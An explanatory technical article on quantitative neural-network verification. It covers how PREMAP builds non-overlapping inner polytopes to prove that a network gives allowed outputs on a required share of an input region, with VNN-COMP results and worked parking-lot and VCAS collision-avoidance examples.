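# Quantitative verification of neural networks: proving that a controller gives allowed outputs on a required share of its input region

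## From "every input" to "at least this share of inputs"

In computer science, neural network verification means proving statements about how a trained neural network behaves on a whole set of inputs. It attracts people who want to use neural networks in aircraft, cars and medical equipment, because a proof can cover all of the infinitely many points in a region, while testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Most work in the field tries to prove that the network's output is acceptable for every input in a given region. Quantitative verification aims to prove a weaker statement, that the output is acceptable on at least a stated share of the region, such as 90%.

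The weaker statement is useful because the strong one is often false, and knowing only that it is false gives little information. It is false for a network that errs on half the region, but also for one that errs only in a thin strip along one edge.

### Networks, regions and allowed outputs

Many of these networks are controllers, which map a measured state, such as positions and speeds, to an action. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) uses a toy controller as its running example. A vehicle's position is a point (x₁, x₂) in a square two units wide. Each quarter of the square is a parking lot, and the network has to pick the lot that contains the vehicle's position. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons each, and four outputs, y₁ to y₄, which give each lot a score, and it picks the lot with the highest score.

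Numbers move through such a network in one direction, from input to output, hence the name "feed-forward". Each hidden layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants, and then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(h) = max(h, 0), to every entry. This replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting function f is continuous, so a small enough change in the input changes the scores only slightly. It is also linear in pieces, because the network reduces to one linear formula as long as no neuron switches between zero and positive output.

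A claim about the network needs two sets. The input region I is the set of inputs that the claim covers. It is usually a box, which gives a range for each input. For the first parking lot, the box is 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. The set O of allowed outputs is defined by linear inequalities on the scores. For example, "the network picks lot 1" becomes y₁ − yᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 2, 3, 4, with ties allowed. Each inequality keeps the points on one side of a flat boundary, and finitely many inequalities together define a polyhedron. A bounded polyhedron, such as a box, is called a polytope. In ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that verification researchers use as a test case, the lowest of five scores determines the turn advisory, so the inequalities are reversed.

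All of this concerns one decision at a time. Determining whether the vehicle ends up in the right lot after a hundred decisions requires analyzing the network and the vehicle's motion together, which takes additional methods.

### The yes/no check

Ordinary verification checks whether f(x) lies in O for every x in I. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that, in practice, tools search for a counterexample, an input in I whose output falls outside O. One counterexample disproves the property, and anyone can check it by running the network on that input. If the tool shows that no counterexample exists, the property holds.

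The best-known instance is local robustness, which requires the network to assign the same class c to every input in a small region of radius ε around an input x₀ that it correctly classifies as c. For an image classifier, the region might contain every picture that differs from the original by at most 2/255 of the brightness range at each pixel. O is again a list of inequalities, y_c − yᵢ ≥ 0.

Researchers proved in 2017 that this check is NP-complete for ReLU networks by encoding 3-SAT, a classic logic puzzle, as a verification problem. No known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case, so faster methods compute bounds instead. They propagate the input ranges through the network layer by layer to get an interval that is guaranteed to contain each output. If the interval sits inside the allowed range, the property holds. If it does not, the result is inconclusive, because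 the interval may be too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give a small example. Let x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1], and compute y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z = y₁ + y₂. Since z = 2x₁, its true range is [−2, 2]. Plain interval arithmetic ignores the fact that y₁ and y₂ share their inputs and returns [−4, 4], so it cannot confirm that z stays below 3, even though it does.

Better methods preserve such dependencies by carrying linear formulas in the original inputs through the network. When this isn't enough, they use branch and bound. They split the region in two, either along an input or by fixing the sign of one neuron, and compute new bounds on each half. They repeat this until they have an answer for every part or run out of time.

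### Where yes/no verifiers stand

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where the organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost. Each test instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight entrants, one of which withdrew, and ranks α,β-CROWN first, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, with α,β-CROWN first again. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track (94%), 1,982 by proof and 1,182 by counterexample. The second-place tool, a newcomer that its developers produced over two months with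 the AI coding tool Claude Code, decided 3,108. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) also treats α,β-CROWN as the state of the art.

Verifiers can now usually settle the yes/no question for small controllers in seconds or minutes. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 instances, which test ten properties across 45 networks of 300 neurons each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds per instance, and α,β-CROWN decided all 186, a count obtained by subtracting its results on the other benchmarks from its total.

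Image classifiers are harder to verify. α,β-CROWN settled 38 (63.3%) of 60 robustness questions about networks trained to be provably robust. But the benchmark's designer picked these questions for difficulty, and 18 of them came from cases on which the same tool had already run for 1,000 seconds without an answer. Over the full pool of 60,000 questions, it timed out on about 5%.

The competition checks counterexamples more strictly than claims of proof. The organisers run the network on each counterexample, but they accept a claim of proof unless a rival tool produces a valid counterexample. In 2026, ACT, tenth in the overall ranking, claimed proofs for all 200 questions about small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN claimed 123. The benchmark's designers had removed the instances for which an attack could find counterexamples, and they warn that it may fail to expose unsound tools. ACT's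 claims may all be correct, but the scores can't confirm this. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to supply the proof itself with each such claim.

α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 1,182 of the instances it decided, or 37%. This is not a failure rate for networks in service, because some benchmarks contain planted counterexamples and 662 of the 1,182 come from a single sentence-classification benchmark. In each case, though, the check stops at one bad input and doesn't show how much of the region is bad.

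### Asking for a share

The preimage is the set of inputs in I that the network maps into O:

f_I⁻¹(O) = {x ∈ I : f(x) ∈ O}

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, an extended version of the 2023 paper, put it in terms of driving: if the action is "drive left", the preimage is the set of car positions at which the network drives left. A quantitative property is a triple (I, O, p), where p is a number between 0 and 1, and it holds when

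vol(f_I⁻¹(O)) / vol(I) ≥ p

Here vol is length when the network has one input, area when it has two, volume when it has three, and so on. In the parking example, I is a square of area 1, so p = 0.9 requires the network to pick lot 1 on at least 0.9 of that area. Volume weights all positions equally, even those a vehicle rarely visits, so a claim about how often the controller errs in use needs a probability distribution over positions instead.

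When p is below 1, a single counterexample is not enough for a refutation, because a point has no area. Continuity helps a little, since a network that is wrong by a clear margin at one point is also wrong on a patch around it. Suppose that y₁ − y₂ equals −0.2 at some position well inside lot 1, and that this difference changes by at most 4 per unit of distance. Then every position closer than 0.05 is wrong too, which makes a disc with an area of about 0.008. Refuting p = 0.9 requires bad patches with a total area above 0.1, or thirteen such discs without overlap. Proving p = 0.9 requires good patches with a total area of 0.9. Both answers therefore require an account of volume, whereas a refutation in the yes/no check can be one line long. Running the network on many random points gives a good estimate of the share, but with a confidence level and a chance of error.

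The bounding methods that serve the yes/no check so well do not carry over directly. They enclose the image, the set of outputs that the region produces, and Zhang and colleagues point out that approximations of the image cannot verify quantitative properties. A case with one input shows why. Let I be the interval [0, 1], let any output of zero or more count as allowed, and compare three functions:

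- f₁(x) = 2x − 1
- f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(2 − 20x)
- f₃(x) = ReLU(20x − 18) − 1

All three functions have the same image, the interval from −1 to 1, but the share of inputs that give allowed outputs is 50% for f₁, 95% for f₂ and 5% for f₃. Even knowing the image exactly would not distinguish them, because the image contains each output once, however much of the input region produces it.

This objection applies when we take the image of the whole region at once. If we split I into a thousand small boxes and run the yes/no check on each, the boxes that pass add up to a provable share. But this method works in the input space, and boxes are a poor way to fill a set with slanted edges.

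### What happens at p = 1

If every input in I gives an allowed output, the preimage is all of I and the share is 1. The yes/no property therefore implies (I, O, 1), and Zhang and colleagues state the relation in this direction only. The converse does not always hold, because a share of 1 still allows bad inputs with a total volume of zero. For example, if f(x) = x on [0, 1] and the property requires f(x) > 0, the yes/no check fails at the input 0, but the share is still 1 because every other input gives an allowed output.

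The problem comes from the strict inequality. Suppose instead that O is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, as any set described with "≥" does. Suppose also that I is a box with positive width in each of its d dimensions. Let x* be any bad input. Its output lies outside O and, because O is closed, so does a small ball around that output. Because f is continuous, every input of I within some distance r of x* has its output in that ball, so it is bad too. These bad inputs contain a whole ball if x* is in the interior of I, and still contain 1/2ᵈ of one if x* is at a corner. They therefore have positive volume, and the share of good inputs is below 1.

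For boxes and "≥" inequalities, (I, O, 1) and the yes/no property are the same claim. The 2023 paper's definition is more general and allows any measurable sets of inputs and outputs, provided that I has positive volume. Under this definition, the two claims can differ. If I is a box plus one isolated point, a violation only at that point makes the yes/no property false but leaves the share at 1. The definition doesn't cover a box in which one input has a fixed value, because the box has zero volume and the ratio is undefined unless that input is dropped.

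Quantitative verification is in general at least as hard as the yes/no check, because it includes that check as a special case. Lowering p weakens the claim, so a proof for p = 0.95 also holds for p = 0.9, but a lower p does not by itself make the claim easier to prove or disprove.

### Approximating the preimage from inside and outside

Since a ReLU network is linear in pieces, its preimage is a finite union of polytopes, and in principle a program can list them all. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, which rules this out for networks of any size. What remains is approximation. An inner approximation is a set that provably lies inside the preimage, and an outer approximation is a set that provably contains it (the papers write under-approximation and over-approximation). If A is an inner and B an outer approximation, then

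vol(A) / vol(I) ≤ true share ≤ vol(B) / vol(I)

Let p be 0.9. If A fills 92% of I, the true share is at least 92% and the property holds. If B fills 97% of I, the true share might be 97%, or 40%, because B can contain any amount of bad input. For any network, the whole region I is an outer approximation that fills 100% of I, so an outer approximation can't prove a lower bound on the true share.

An outer approximation cannot prove that the share of allowed inputs reaches p, but it can refute it. If the outer approximation B fills only 85% of I, the share cannot reach 90%, and False is a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that outer approximations are not applicable to quantitative verification. An inner approximation that fills 80% of I does not refute the 90% requirement, because an approximation that falls short of p may only need more computing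 time. One example in *PREMAP* obscures this by describing the property as a claim about the volume of the generated approximation, although the definition refers to the preimage itself.

In both papers, each inner approximation is a union of polytopes that do not overlap, so their volumes can be added without double counting. Dividing the sum by the volume of I gives the certified proportion, the share of I that is proven to produce allowed outputs.

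A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it returns True. It is complete if it always returns True or False, never Unknown, and its False answers are correct. Neither is enough alone, since a program that always returns Unknown is sound, and one that always returns True is complete by this definition because it never returns a wrong False. A verifier that is both sound and complete answers every question correctly, given unlimited time. α,β-CROWN uses a complete search for ReLU networks, but the competition's time limits still left it without an answer on 208 instances in 2026.

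A sound algorithm can still give wrong answers if it is implemented incorrectly. The organisers of the 2026 competition scored 94 of NeuralSAT's answers, and one of α,β-CROWN's, as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. Rounding in computer arithmetic can also cause wrong answers, since many of the underlying proofs assume exact real numbers. A quantitative verifier must also correctly compare the volume of its polytopes with p times the volume of I. If it only estimates the polytopes' volume from sample points, its True is an estimate as well.

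## A parking network: building non-overlapping polytopes inside the set of good inputs

To prove that a network gives allowed outputs on 90% of a region, we need sets of good inputs whose volumes we can add up. PREMAP, a method by Zhang and colleagues, builds these sets from the linear formulas that yes/no verifiers carry through a network. A yes/no verifier reduces each formula to its lowest value in the region. PREMAP keeps the formulas, because the inputs at which all of them are zero or more form a polytope in which every input gives an allowed output.

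### Replacing a neuron by two straight lines

Everything in a ReLU network is linear except ReLU itself, which has a kink at zero. Let h be the number that enters a ReLU neuron, and suppose that h stays between l and u for every input in the region. There are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive, and its output is 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active, and its output is h.
- If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable. Its output may be 0 for some inputs and h for others, so we can't rely on a single linear formula.

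Inactive and active neurons need no approximation. For an unstable neuron, linear relaxation replaces the kinked graph by two straight lines, one below it and one above it:

αh ≤ ReLU(h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Since the graph bends upwards, it never rises above that line. The lower line passes through the origin with slope α, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. When h is positive, αh is at most h, and when h is negative, αh is at most 0, so the lower line never rises above the graph.

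This relaxation is older than PREMAP. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which describes part of the method inside α,β-CROWN, uses the same two lines. It also discusses a tighter option that uses both 0 and h as lower bounds, so that three lines enclose the graph in a triangle. This option requires a linear-programming solver, which is slow on large networks, whereas a single lower line allows plain substitution.

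The upper line is furthest from the graph at h = 0, where the gap is −ul/(u − l). If h ranges from −1 to 1, the gap is 0.5. If a smaller region narrows the range to between −0.5 and 0.5, the gap falls to 0.25. This is why cutting a region into pieces improves the bounds.

### Substituting back to the inputs

The next step is to combine the lines for single neurons into one linear formula for the whole network. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ range over the unit square and that

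y = 2·ReLU(h₁) − 3·ReLU(h₂) + 1, with h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

Both h₁ and h₂ range from −1 to 1, so both neurons are unstable. We want a linear formula that never exceeds y. The first neuron has a positive coefficient, so we replace ReLU(h₁) by its lower line, αh₁. The second has a negative coefficient, so we need its upper line, (h₂ + 1)/2, because subtracting too much makes the result too small, which is safe. This gives

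y ≥ 2αh₁ − 1.5(h₂ + 1) + 1 = (2α − 1.5)x₁ − (2α + 1.5)x₂ + 1

For a formula that is never below y, we swap the two choices.

In a deeper network, h₁ and h₂ are weighted sums of the outputs of an earlier layer. The program substitutes those sums, collects the coefficient of each earlier neuron, and applies the same sign rule again. It repeats this layer by layer until only the inputs remain, which is why researchers call it backward propagation. Because the program collects the coefficients before it approximates anything, the contributions of h₁ and h₂ can partly cancel when both depend on the same earlier neuron. Plain interval arithmetic misses such cancellations.

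The program also needs l and u for every neuron. It finds them by treating each hidden layer in turn as if it were the output, computing linear bounds for it, and taking their lowest and highest values over the box. A linear formula is lowest when each input with a positive coefficient is at the low end of its range and each input with a negative coefficient is at the high end. In the first hidden layer the ranges are exact, because h is a linear function of the inputs. In later layers they can be too wide, which makes the lines for those neurons looser than necessary.

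### One flat boundary for each output constraint

Write the K inequalities that define the allowed outputs O as cᵢ·y + dᵢ ≥ 0. For lot 1 there are three, beginning with y₁ − y₂ ≥ 0. Define

gᵢ(x) = cᵢ·f(x) + dᵢ

This amounts to adding one more linear layer at the end of the network. An input x in the region is good exactly when every gᵢ(x) is zero or more. Bounding the difference y₁ − y₂ directly gives a tighter bound than bounding y₁ and y₂ separately, because the same neurons feed both scores.

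For a box C, backward propagation produces linear formulas Lᵢ and Uᵢ such that

Lᵢ(x) ≤ gᵢ(x) ≤ Uᵢ(x) for every x in C

The inequality Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 describes a half-space, the points on one side of a flat boundary. With two inputs, the boundary is a straight line. The inner polytope T is the set of x in C that satisfy Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i. Each output constraint gives one of the half-spaces that define T, and the sides of the box give the others.

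T lies inside the preimage. For any x in T, gᵢ(x) ≥ Lᵢ(x) because x is in C, and Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 because x is in T. So gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i, which means that f(x) is in O.

The upper formulas give an outer polytope by the same reasoning. If x is in the preimage, then Uᵢ(x) ≥ gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i, so x is in the polytope defined by the inequalities Uᵢ(x) ≥ 0. Neither argument depends on how the program chose the slopes α or the box C.

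### A network with one neuron

A network with one ReLU neuron is small enough to work through by hand. Let I be the unit square, let

g(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and let an output count as allowed when g(x) ≥ 0. The good inputs are those with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5. They fill the square except for a triangle in the upper right corner with two sides of length 0.5, so the true share is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875.

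Suppose that we don't know this and only have the bounds. Over the whole square, h = x₁ + x₂ − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, and the upper line for the neuron is (h + 1)/2, or (x₁ + x₂)/2. The neuron has a negative coefficient, so the lower bound on g uses the upper line:

g(x) ≥ 0.5 − (x₁ + x₂)/2

The right-hand side is zero or more when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, so the first inner polytope is the triangle below the square's diagonal. It certifies a share of 0.50. No choice of α can enlarge it, because α appears only in the lower line.

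We now cut the square at x₁ = 0.5 and compute new bounds for each half. In the left half, h is at most 0.5, so the upper line is flatter, and the bound proves that every point in that half is good. In the right half, the polytope covers half the area. The certified proportion rises to 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. Cutting the right half at x₂ = 0.5 raises it to 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875, which is the true proportion.

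| Part of the square | Range of h | Lower bound on g | Inner polytope | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | −1 to 1 | 1/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.50 |
| Left half | −1 to 0.5 | 1/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/3 | the whole half | 0.50 |
| Right half | −0.5 to 1 | 5/6 − 2(x₁ + x₂)/3 | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.25 | 0.25 |
| Lower right quarter | −0.5 to 0.5 | 3/4 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 | the whole quarter | 0.25 |
| Upper right quarter | 0 to 1 | 3/2 − (x₁ + x₂) | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 | 0.125 |

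In the upper right quarter, h is never negative, so the neuron is active and the bound equals g. In the left half and the lower right quarter, the neuron is still unstable and the bound is loose, but it is enough to show that every point there is good.

The polytopes for different pieces meet only along the cuts, so we can add their areas. We can prove p = 0.5 with one polytope, p = 0.75 with two, and p = 0.875 with three.

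### A refutation from outside

The same neuron shows how an outer polytope can disprove a property. For an upper bound on g we use the lower line, which brings in α:

g(x) ≤ 0.5 − α(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

With α = 1 the right-hand side is 1.5 − x₁ − x₂, so the outer polytope is the part of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5. Its area is 0.875. The true share can't be larger than that, which proves without any splits that the property with p = 0.9 is false.

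The bound is valid for every choice of slope, but it refutes p = 0.9 only if the slope α is above about 0.905. With α = 0 the bound is g(x) ≤ 0.5, which excludes nothing. With α = 0.75 the outer polytope has an area of about 0.944, which is still too large.

Before any split, the inner and outer areas give lower and upper bounds of 0.50 and 0.875 on the true share. We can prove that the share is at least p for any p up to 0.50 and refute it for any p above 0.875, but we need to split to decide the values in between. The first split raises the lower bound to 0.75 and leaves the upper bound at 0.875. After the second, the two bounds are equal.

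The verification algorithm in *PREMAP* does not use outer polytopes. With splits along the inputs, it would certify 0.875 of this square after two splits, keep splitting to try to reach 0.9, and return Unknown at its iteration limit. With an outer bound, it would have correctly returned False at the start. The software can already compute both inner and outer approximations, so adding this check seems easy.

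### First bounds on the parking network

The parking network works the same way, with more neurons and three output constraints. Both papers describe the network as having two hidden layers of ten neurons in the running example but one hidden layer of 20 in the experiments. With one hidden layer, the ranges l and u are exact, and the only error comes from the straight lines.

Zhang and colleagues compute bounds for lot 1 over the whole area of four lots. Two of the three lower bounds are

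L₂(x) = −4.12x₁ + x₂ + 2.98

L₃(x) = 0.33x₁ − x₂ + 0.63

The subscripts refer to the competing lot. At the centre of lot 1, where x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, L₂ is 1.42 and L₃ is about 0.3, so the network's score for lot 1 exceeds its score for lot 2 by at least 1.42 and its score for lot 3 by at least 0.3. At x₁ = 0.9, x₂ = 0.1, L₂ is about −0.63. The network may still pick lot 1 there, but the bound does not prove it. (The 2023 paper prints its own version of L₃ with the constant −0.60. No position in lot 1 satisfies that inequality, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.)

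These two inequalities leave an area of about 0.64, all of it inside lot 1, which has an area of 1. The bound for lot 4, which the example omits, can only remove more. So a single polytope from this first pass certifies at most 64% of lot 1. The three upper bounds are

U₂(x) = −12.23x₁ − x₂ + 15.18

U₃(x) = −0.01x₁ − x₂ + 1.18

U₄(x) = −1.06x₁ − x₂ + 2.24

They enclose an area of about 1.39, so the network assigns at most about 35% of the four-lot area to lot 1. A perfect network would assign 25%. The lower and upper bounds are far apart, and as before, splitting can tighten them.

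### Deciding where to split

In the one-neuron example we could see where to cut. A program needs a rule, because careless splitting gets expensive. Cutting a box once along each of its d inputs produces 2ᵈ pieces, which is 4 for the parking network but 1,024 for a network with ten inputs. For images, PREMAP splits on the signs of neurons instead. For controllers with few inputs, it runs the following loop:

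1. Choose the subregion where the polytope misses the most good inputs.
2. For each input in turn, try cutting that subregion at the midpoint of the input's range, and keep the cut that works best.
3. Compute a polytope for each of the two halves, with slopes tuned to make it large.
4. Replace the old subregion and its polytope by the two new ones.

The loop stops when the estimated volume of all the polytopes reaches a target, or after a fixed number of rounds.

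For step 1 the program draws N random points in each subregion and runs the network on them. It counts how many are good and how many are in the polytope, and estimates the missing volume as

(volume of the subregion / N) × (number of good points − number of points in the polytope)

In the one-neuron example, after the first cut, the polytope on the left fills its half, so the estimate there is 0. On the right, about 750 of 1,000 random points would be good, and about 500 of those would be in the polytope. The estimate there is (0.5/1,000) × 250 = 0.125, so the program splits the right half next.

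Step 2 selects which of the two inputs to cut. Cutting the right half at x₂ = 0.5 raises its certified area from 0.25 to 0.375, as the table shows. Cutting it at x₁ = 0.75 would give two tall strips with certified areas of about 0.177 and 0.125, a total of 0.302, so the cut at x₂ = 0.5 is better. A common rule that takes less computation is to cut the longest side of the box. It would make the same choice here, but Zhang and colleagues found that it gains less volume per split in general, because the longest side isn't always the one that affects the network most.

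The 2023 paper chose the cut that gave the two new polytopes the largest total volume. This criterion often fails in the first few rounds, when the bounds are so loose that the polytopes can be empty whichever input the program cuts, and every candidate scores zero. The newer version therefore also measures how close each sample point comes to satisfying the inequalities, by applying the sigmoid function, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), to the smallest of the values L₁(x), …, L_K(x) at that point. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a point just outside the polytope scores almost as much as one just inside, and a point far outside scores almost nothing. On three larger controllers, the new rule reduced the number of inner polytopes by 43.6% on average and the computing time by 51.0%.

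### Choosing the slopes

Every unstable neuron has a slope α, and the program can tune the slopes separately for each output constraint. Yes/no verifiers tune them to get the highest possible guarantee at the worst point of the region. This program tunes them to get a large polytope, which can require opposite slopes.

For one input x between −1 and 1 and g(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.25, the good inputs are those with x ≥ 0.25, or 37.5% of the interval. The lower bound on g is αx − 0.25, and its lowest value, at x = −1, is −α − 0.25. A yes/no verifier would use α = 0 to make this lowest value as high as possible, but the bound is then −0.25 everywhere and the inner polytope is empty. With α = 1, the bound is much lower at x = −1, but it is zero or more exactly when x ≥ 0.25, so the polytope contains all the good inputs.

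To find good slopes automatically, the program uses gradient descent, which changes all the slopes a little at a time in whatever direction improves a score. The obvious score is the number of sample points in the polytope. Unfortunately, a tiny change in a slope usually moves no sample point across the boundary, so the count stays the same and gives no direction. Zhang and colleagues smooth the count in two steps. First, they replace the sharp test "inside or outside" by the sigmoid, as they do when choosing the cut. Second, they replace the minimum over the K constraints by a formula built from the log-sum-exp function,

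LSE(y₁, …, y_K) = log(e^y₁ + … + e^y_K)

which is a smooth stand-in for the maximum. Changing the signs before and after turns it into a stand-in for the minimum. With sample points x⁽¹⁾ to x⁽ᴺ⁾, the score is

(volume of the subregion / N) × Σⱼ σ(−LSE(−L₁(x⁽ʲ⁾), …, −L_K(x⁽ʲ⁾)))

After each step, the program moves any slope outside the range 0 to 1 back into it, so the bounds stay valid.

The smoothed score is a poor measure of volume. In the example with one input, a very large sample would give an average score of about 0.438 for α = 0 and 0.442 for α = 1, while the true shares are 0 and 0.375. The score is still slightly higher for the better slope, which is all that the tuning needs. The score is less accurate still when there are several constraints. For example, a sample point where L₁, L₂ and L₃ are 0.3, 0.5 and 2 is inside the polytope and should count as 1, but it contributes only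 about 0.40.

### Why random samples don't weaken the proof

Random samples affect which subregion the program splits, which input it splits along, and which slopes it uses. But the short proof above applies to every box and to every slope from 0 to 1, so each inner polytope contains only good inputs, whatever the samples are. An unlucky sample can waste a split or produce a small polytope, which makes the program take longer.

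For the same reason, the loop can stop at any point and leave a usable result. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* about PREMAP2, a successor to PREMAP that keeps the same overall loop. They report that PREMAP2 runs at least ten times faster than PREMAP on reinforcement-learning control tasks, partly because it computes tighter bounds and needs fewer splits.

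A proof requires the exact volume of the polytopes, so an estimate from samples is not enough. With two inputs, the volume is the area of a few polygons, which is easy to compute from their corners, but the computation becomes harder as the number of inputs grows.

Without the tuning, each neuron keeps its slope α when the program splits a region in two, and the split can never reduce the certified volume. The range of h on each half is no wider than before, so the upper line joins two points on the graph that are no farther apart, and it moves down or stays put. The lower line doesn't change. If the neuron becomes active or inactive, its exact output replaces both lines. For a network with one hidden layer, each lower bound Lᵢ is therefore at least as high as before at every point of the half, and no point drops out of the polytope. Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to deeper networks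 layer by layer.

They add that these results are "valid without stochastic optimisation". The restriction matters because the tuning maximises a smoothed score on a finite set of random points, so the slopes it finds for one half could give a smaller polytope than the inherited slopes would. A program could guard against this by keeping the old inequalities wherever they give a larger polytope, since they are still valid on the smaller region.

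A split never loses volume, but it may not gain any either. Repeated cuts along the inputs may approach the preimage, but the polytopes may never match it exactly. In the one-neuron example, they matched it after two cuts because the numbers were convenient.

### Results for the four lots

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop once for each lot, over the whole four-lot area. Their target coverage ratio, which is the volume of the approximation divided by the volume of the preimage, was 0.90 for inner approximations and 1.10 for outer ones.

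| Lot | Inner polytopes | Time (s) | Inner coverage | Outer polytopes | Time (s) | Outer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.116 | 0.957 | 4 | 1.121 | 1.092 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.235 | 0.948 | 4 | 1.336 | 1.074 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.074 | 0.952 | 4 | 1.129 | 1.098 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.055 | 0.922 | 3 | 1.004 | 1.061 |

Three or four polytopes were enough for each lot. Each run took about a second, while computing the exact preimage took more than 50 minutes per lot. The loop stopped as soon as it reached its target, so the coverage of 0.92 to 0.96 reflects the stopping rule, not a limit of the method.

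The newer rules for splitting make little difference on a problem this small, because there are only two inputs to choose from. The 2023 paper reached an average inner coverage of 93.7% in 0.72 seconds, compared with 94.5% in 1.12 seconds under the newer rules. Invprop, a rival method designed for outer approximations, was faster and tighter than PREMAP on those, with an average coverage of 105.9% in 0.84 seconds against 108.1% in 1.15 seconds. Its inner approximations took longer and covered less, averaging 90.9% in 2.4 seconds. Invprop also builds them by removing polytopes from the region, so the result is not a set of separate pieces whose areas can be added.

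A coverage ratio of 0.957 for lot 1 means that the polytopes contain about 95.7% of the positions for which the network picks lot 1, not that 95.7% of the four-lot area is certified. A perfect network would pick lot 1 in a quarter of that area, so the certified proportion would be about 24%. The coverage ratio is also partly an estimate, because the preimage volume in its denominator comes from random samples. It doesn't measure whether the network is right, since a network that picked lot 1 everywhere could have a coverage ratio of 1.

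In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues proved a property of this network. They took lot 1 alone as the input region I, required the network to pick lot 1, and set p = 0.95. After 0.942 seconds, the program had two polytopes whose estimated area exceeded the target. It then computed their exact area, which was 95.2% of the lot and so proved the property. The network therefore picks the wrong lot on at most 4.8% of the positions in lot 1. The true figure may be much lower, because the program stopped once it had passed 95% and did not examine the rest.

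## A vertical collision-avoidance network: exact volume and a proof of 90%

The last step in the proof for the parking network was to compute the area of two polygons. With more inputs, the last step is to compute a volume. Zhang and colleagues did this for VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and proved that one of its networks gives the right advice on at least 90% of a set of encounters.

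### The encounter

VCAS advises a pilot whether to climb, descend or do nothing when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Julian and Kochenderfer described it in 2019. It has nine networks, one for each advisory that the system may have given a moment earlier. Each network has one hidden layer of 21 ReLU neurons and nine outputs, which score the nine possible advisories. The highest score wins. The four inputs, with the ranges that Zhang and colleagues chose, are:

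| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| h, the intruder's altitude relative to the pilot's own aircraft (feet) | −8,000 to 0 |
| v, the own aircraft's climb rate (feet per second) | 0 to 100 |
| the intruder's climb rate (feet per second) | −30 |
| t, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation (seconds) | 0 to 40 |

The intruder is below and descending, while the own aircraft is level or climbing, so the two are moving apart. If the intruder is 1,000 feet below, v is 50 and t is 20, the vertical gap grows to 1,000 + (50 + 30) × 20 = 2,600 feet by the time the aircraft are close horizontally. The correct advisory is "clear of conflict", which is output 1, so the allowed outputs are those with y₁ − yᵢ ≥ 0 for i = 2, …, 9. The required share is p = 0.9.

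"Clear of conflict" is not the right output everywhere in this region, since at h = 0 and t = 0 the aircraft are at the same altitude and about to meet. But if we count a gap of less than 100 feet as a conflict, conflicts fill only about 0.02% of the region, too little to matter for a 90% claim.

The intruder's fixed climb rate is a bigger problem, since it leaves the share undefined unless we drop that input. A fixed input only contributes a constant to each hidden neuron, so we can drop it by adding that constant to the neuron's existing one. The resulting network has three inputs and computes the same scores.

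The region is a three-dimensional box with a volume of 8,000 × 100 × 40 = 32 million, and the polytopes must fill 90% of it, or 28.8 million. Rescaling the inputs doesn't change this share, because it multiplies the volumes of the region and of every polytope by the same factor. During training, VCAS rescales its inputs to run from −1 to 1. If that maps the full ranges of the system (h from −8,000 to 8,000, v from −100 to 100, t from 0 to 40), the region becomes a 1 × 1 × 2 box with a volume of 2, and the polytopes must fill 1.8.

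### Why the polytopes must not overlap

Suppose two polytopes each fill 50% of the region and overlap in 10% of it. Their volumes add up to 100%, but together they cover only 90%. A program that added the volumes could wrongly certify that they cover at least 95%.

For two overlapping sets, the correction is easy:

vol(A ∪ B) = vol(A) + vol(B) − vol(A ∩ B)

For three polytopes, we add their volumes, subtract the volumes of the three pairwise overlaps, and add back the volume that all three share. For n polytopes, this inclusion-exclusion formula has up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms, one for each nonempty subset. Six polytopes could therefore require 63 volumes, and twenty could require more than a million. If the polytopes don't overlap, n volumes are enough.

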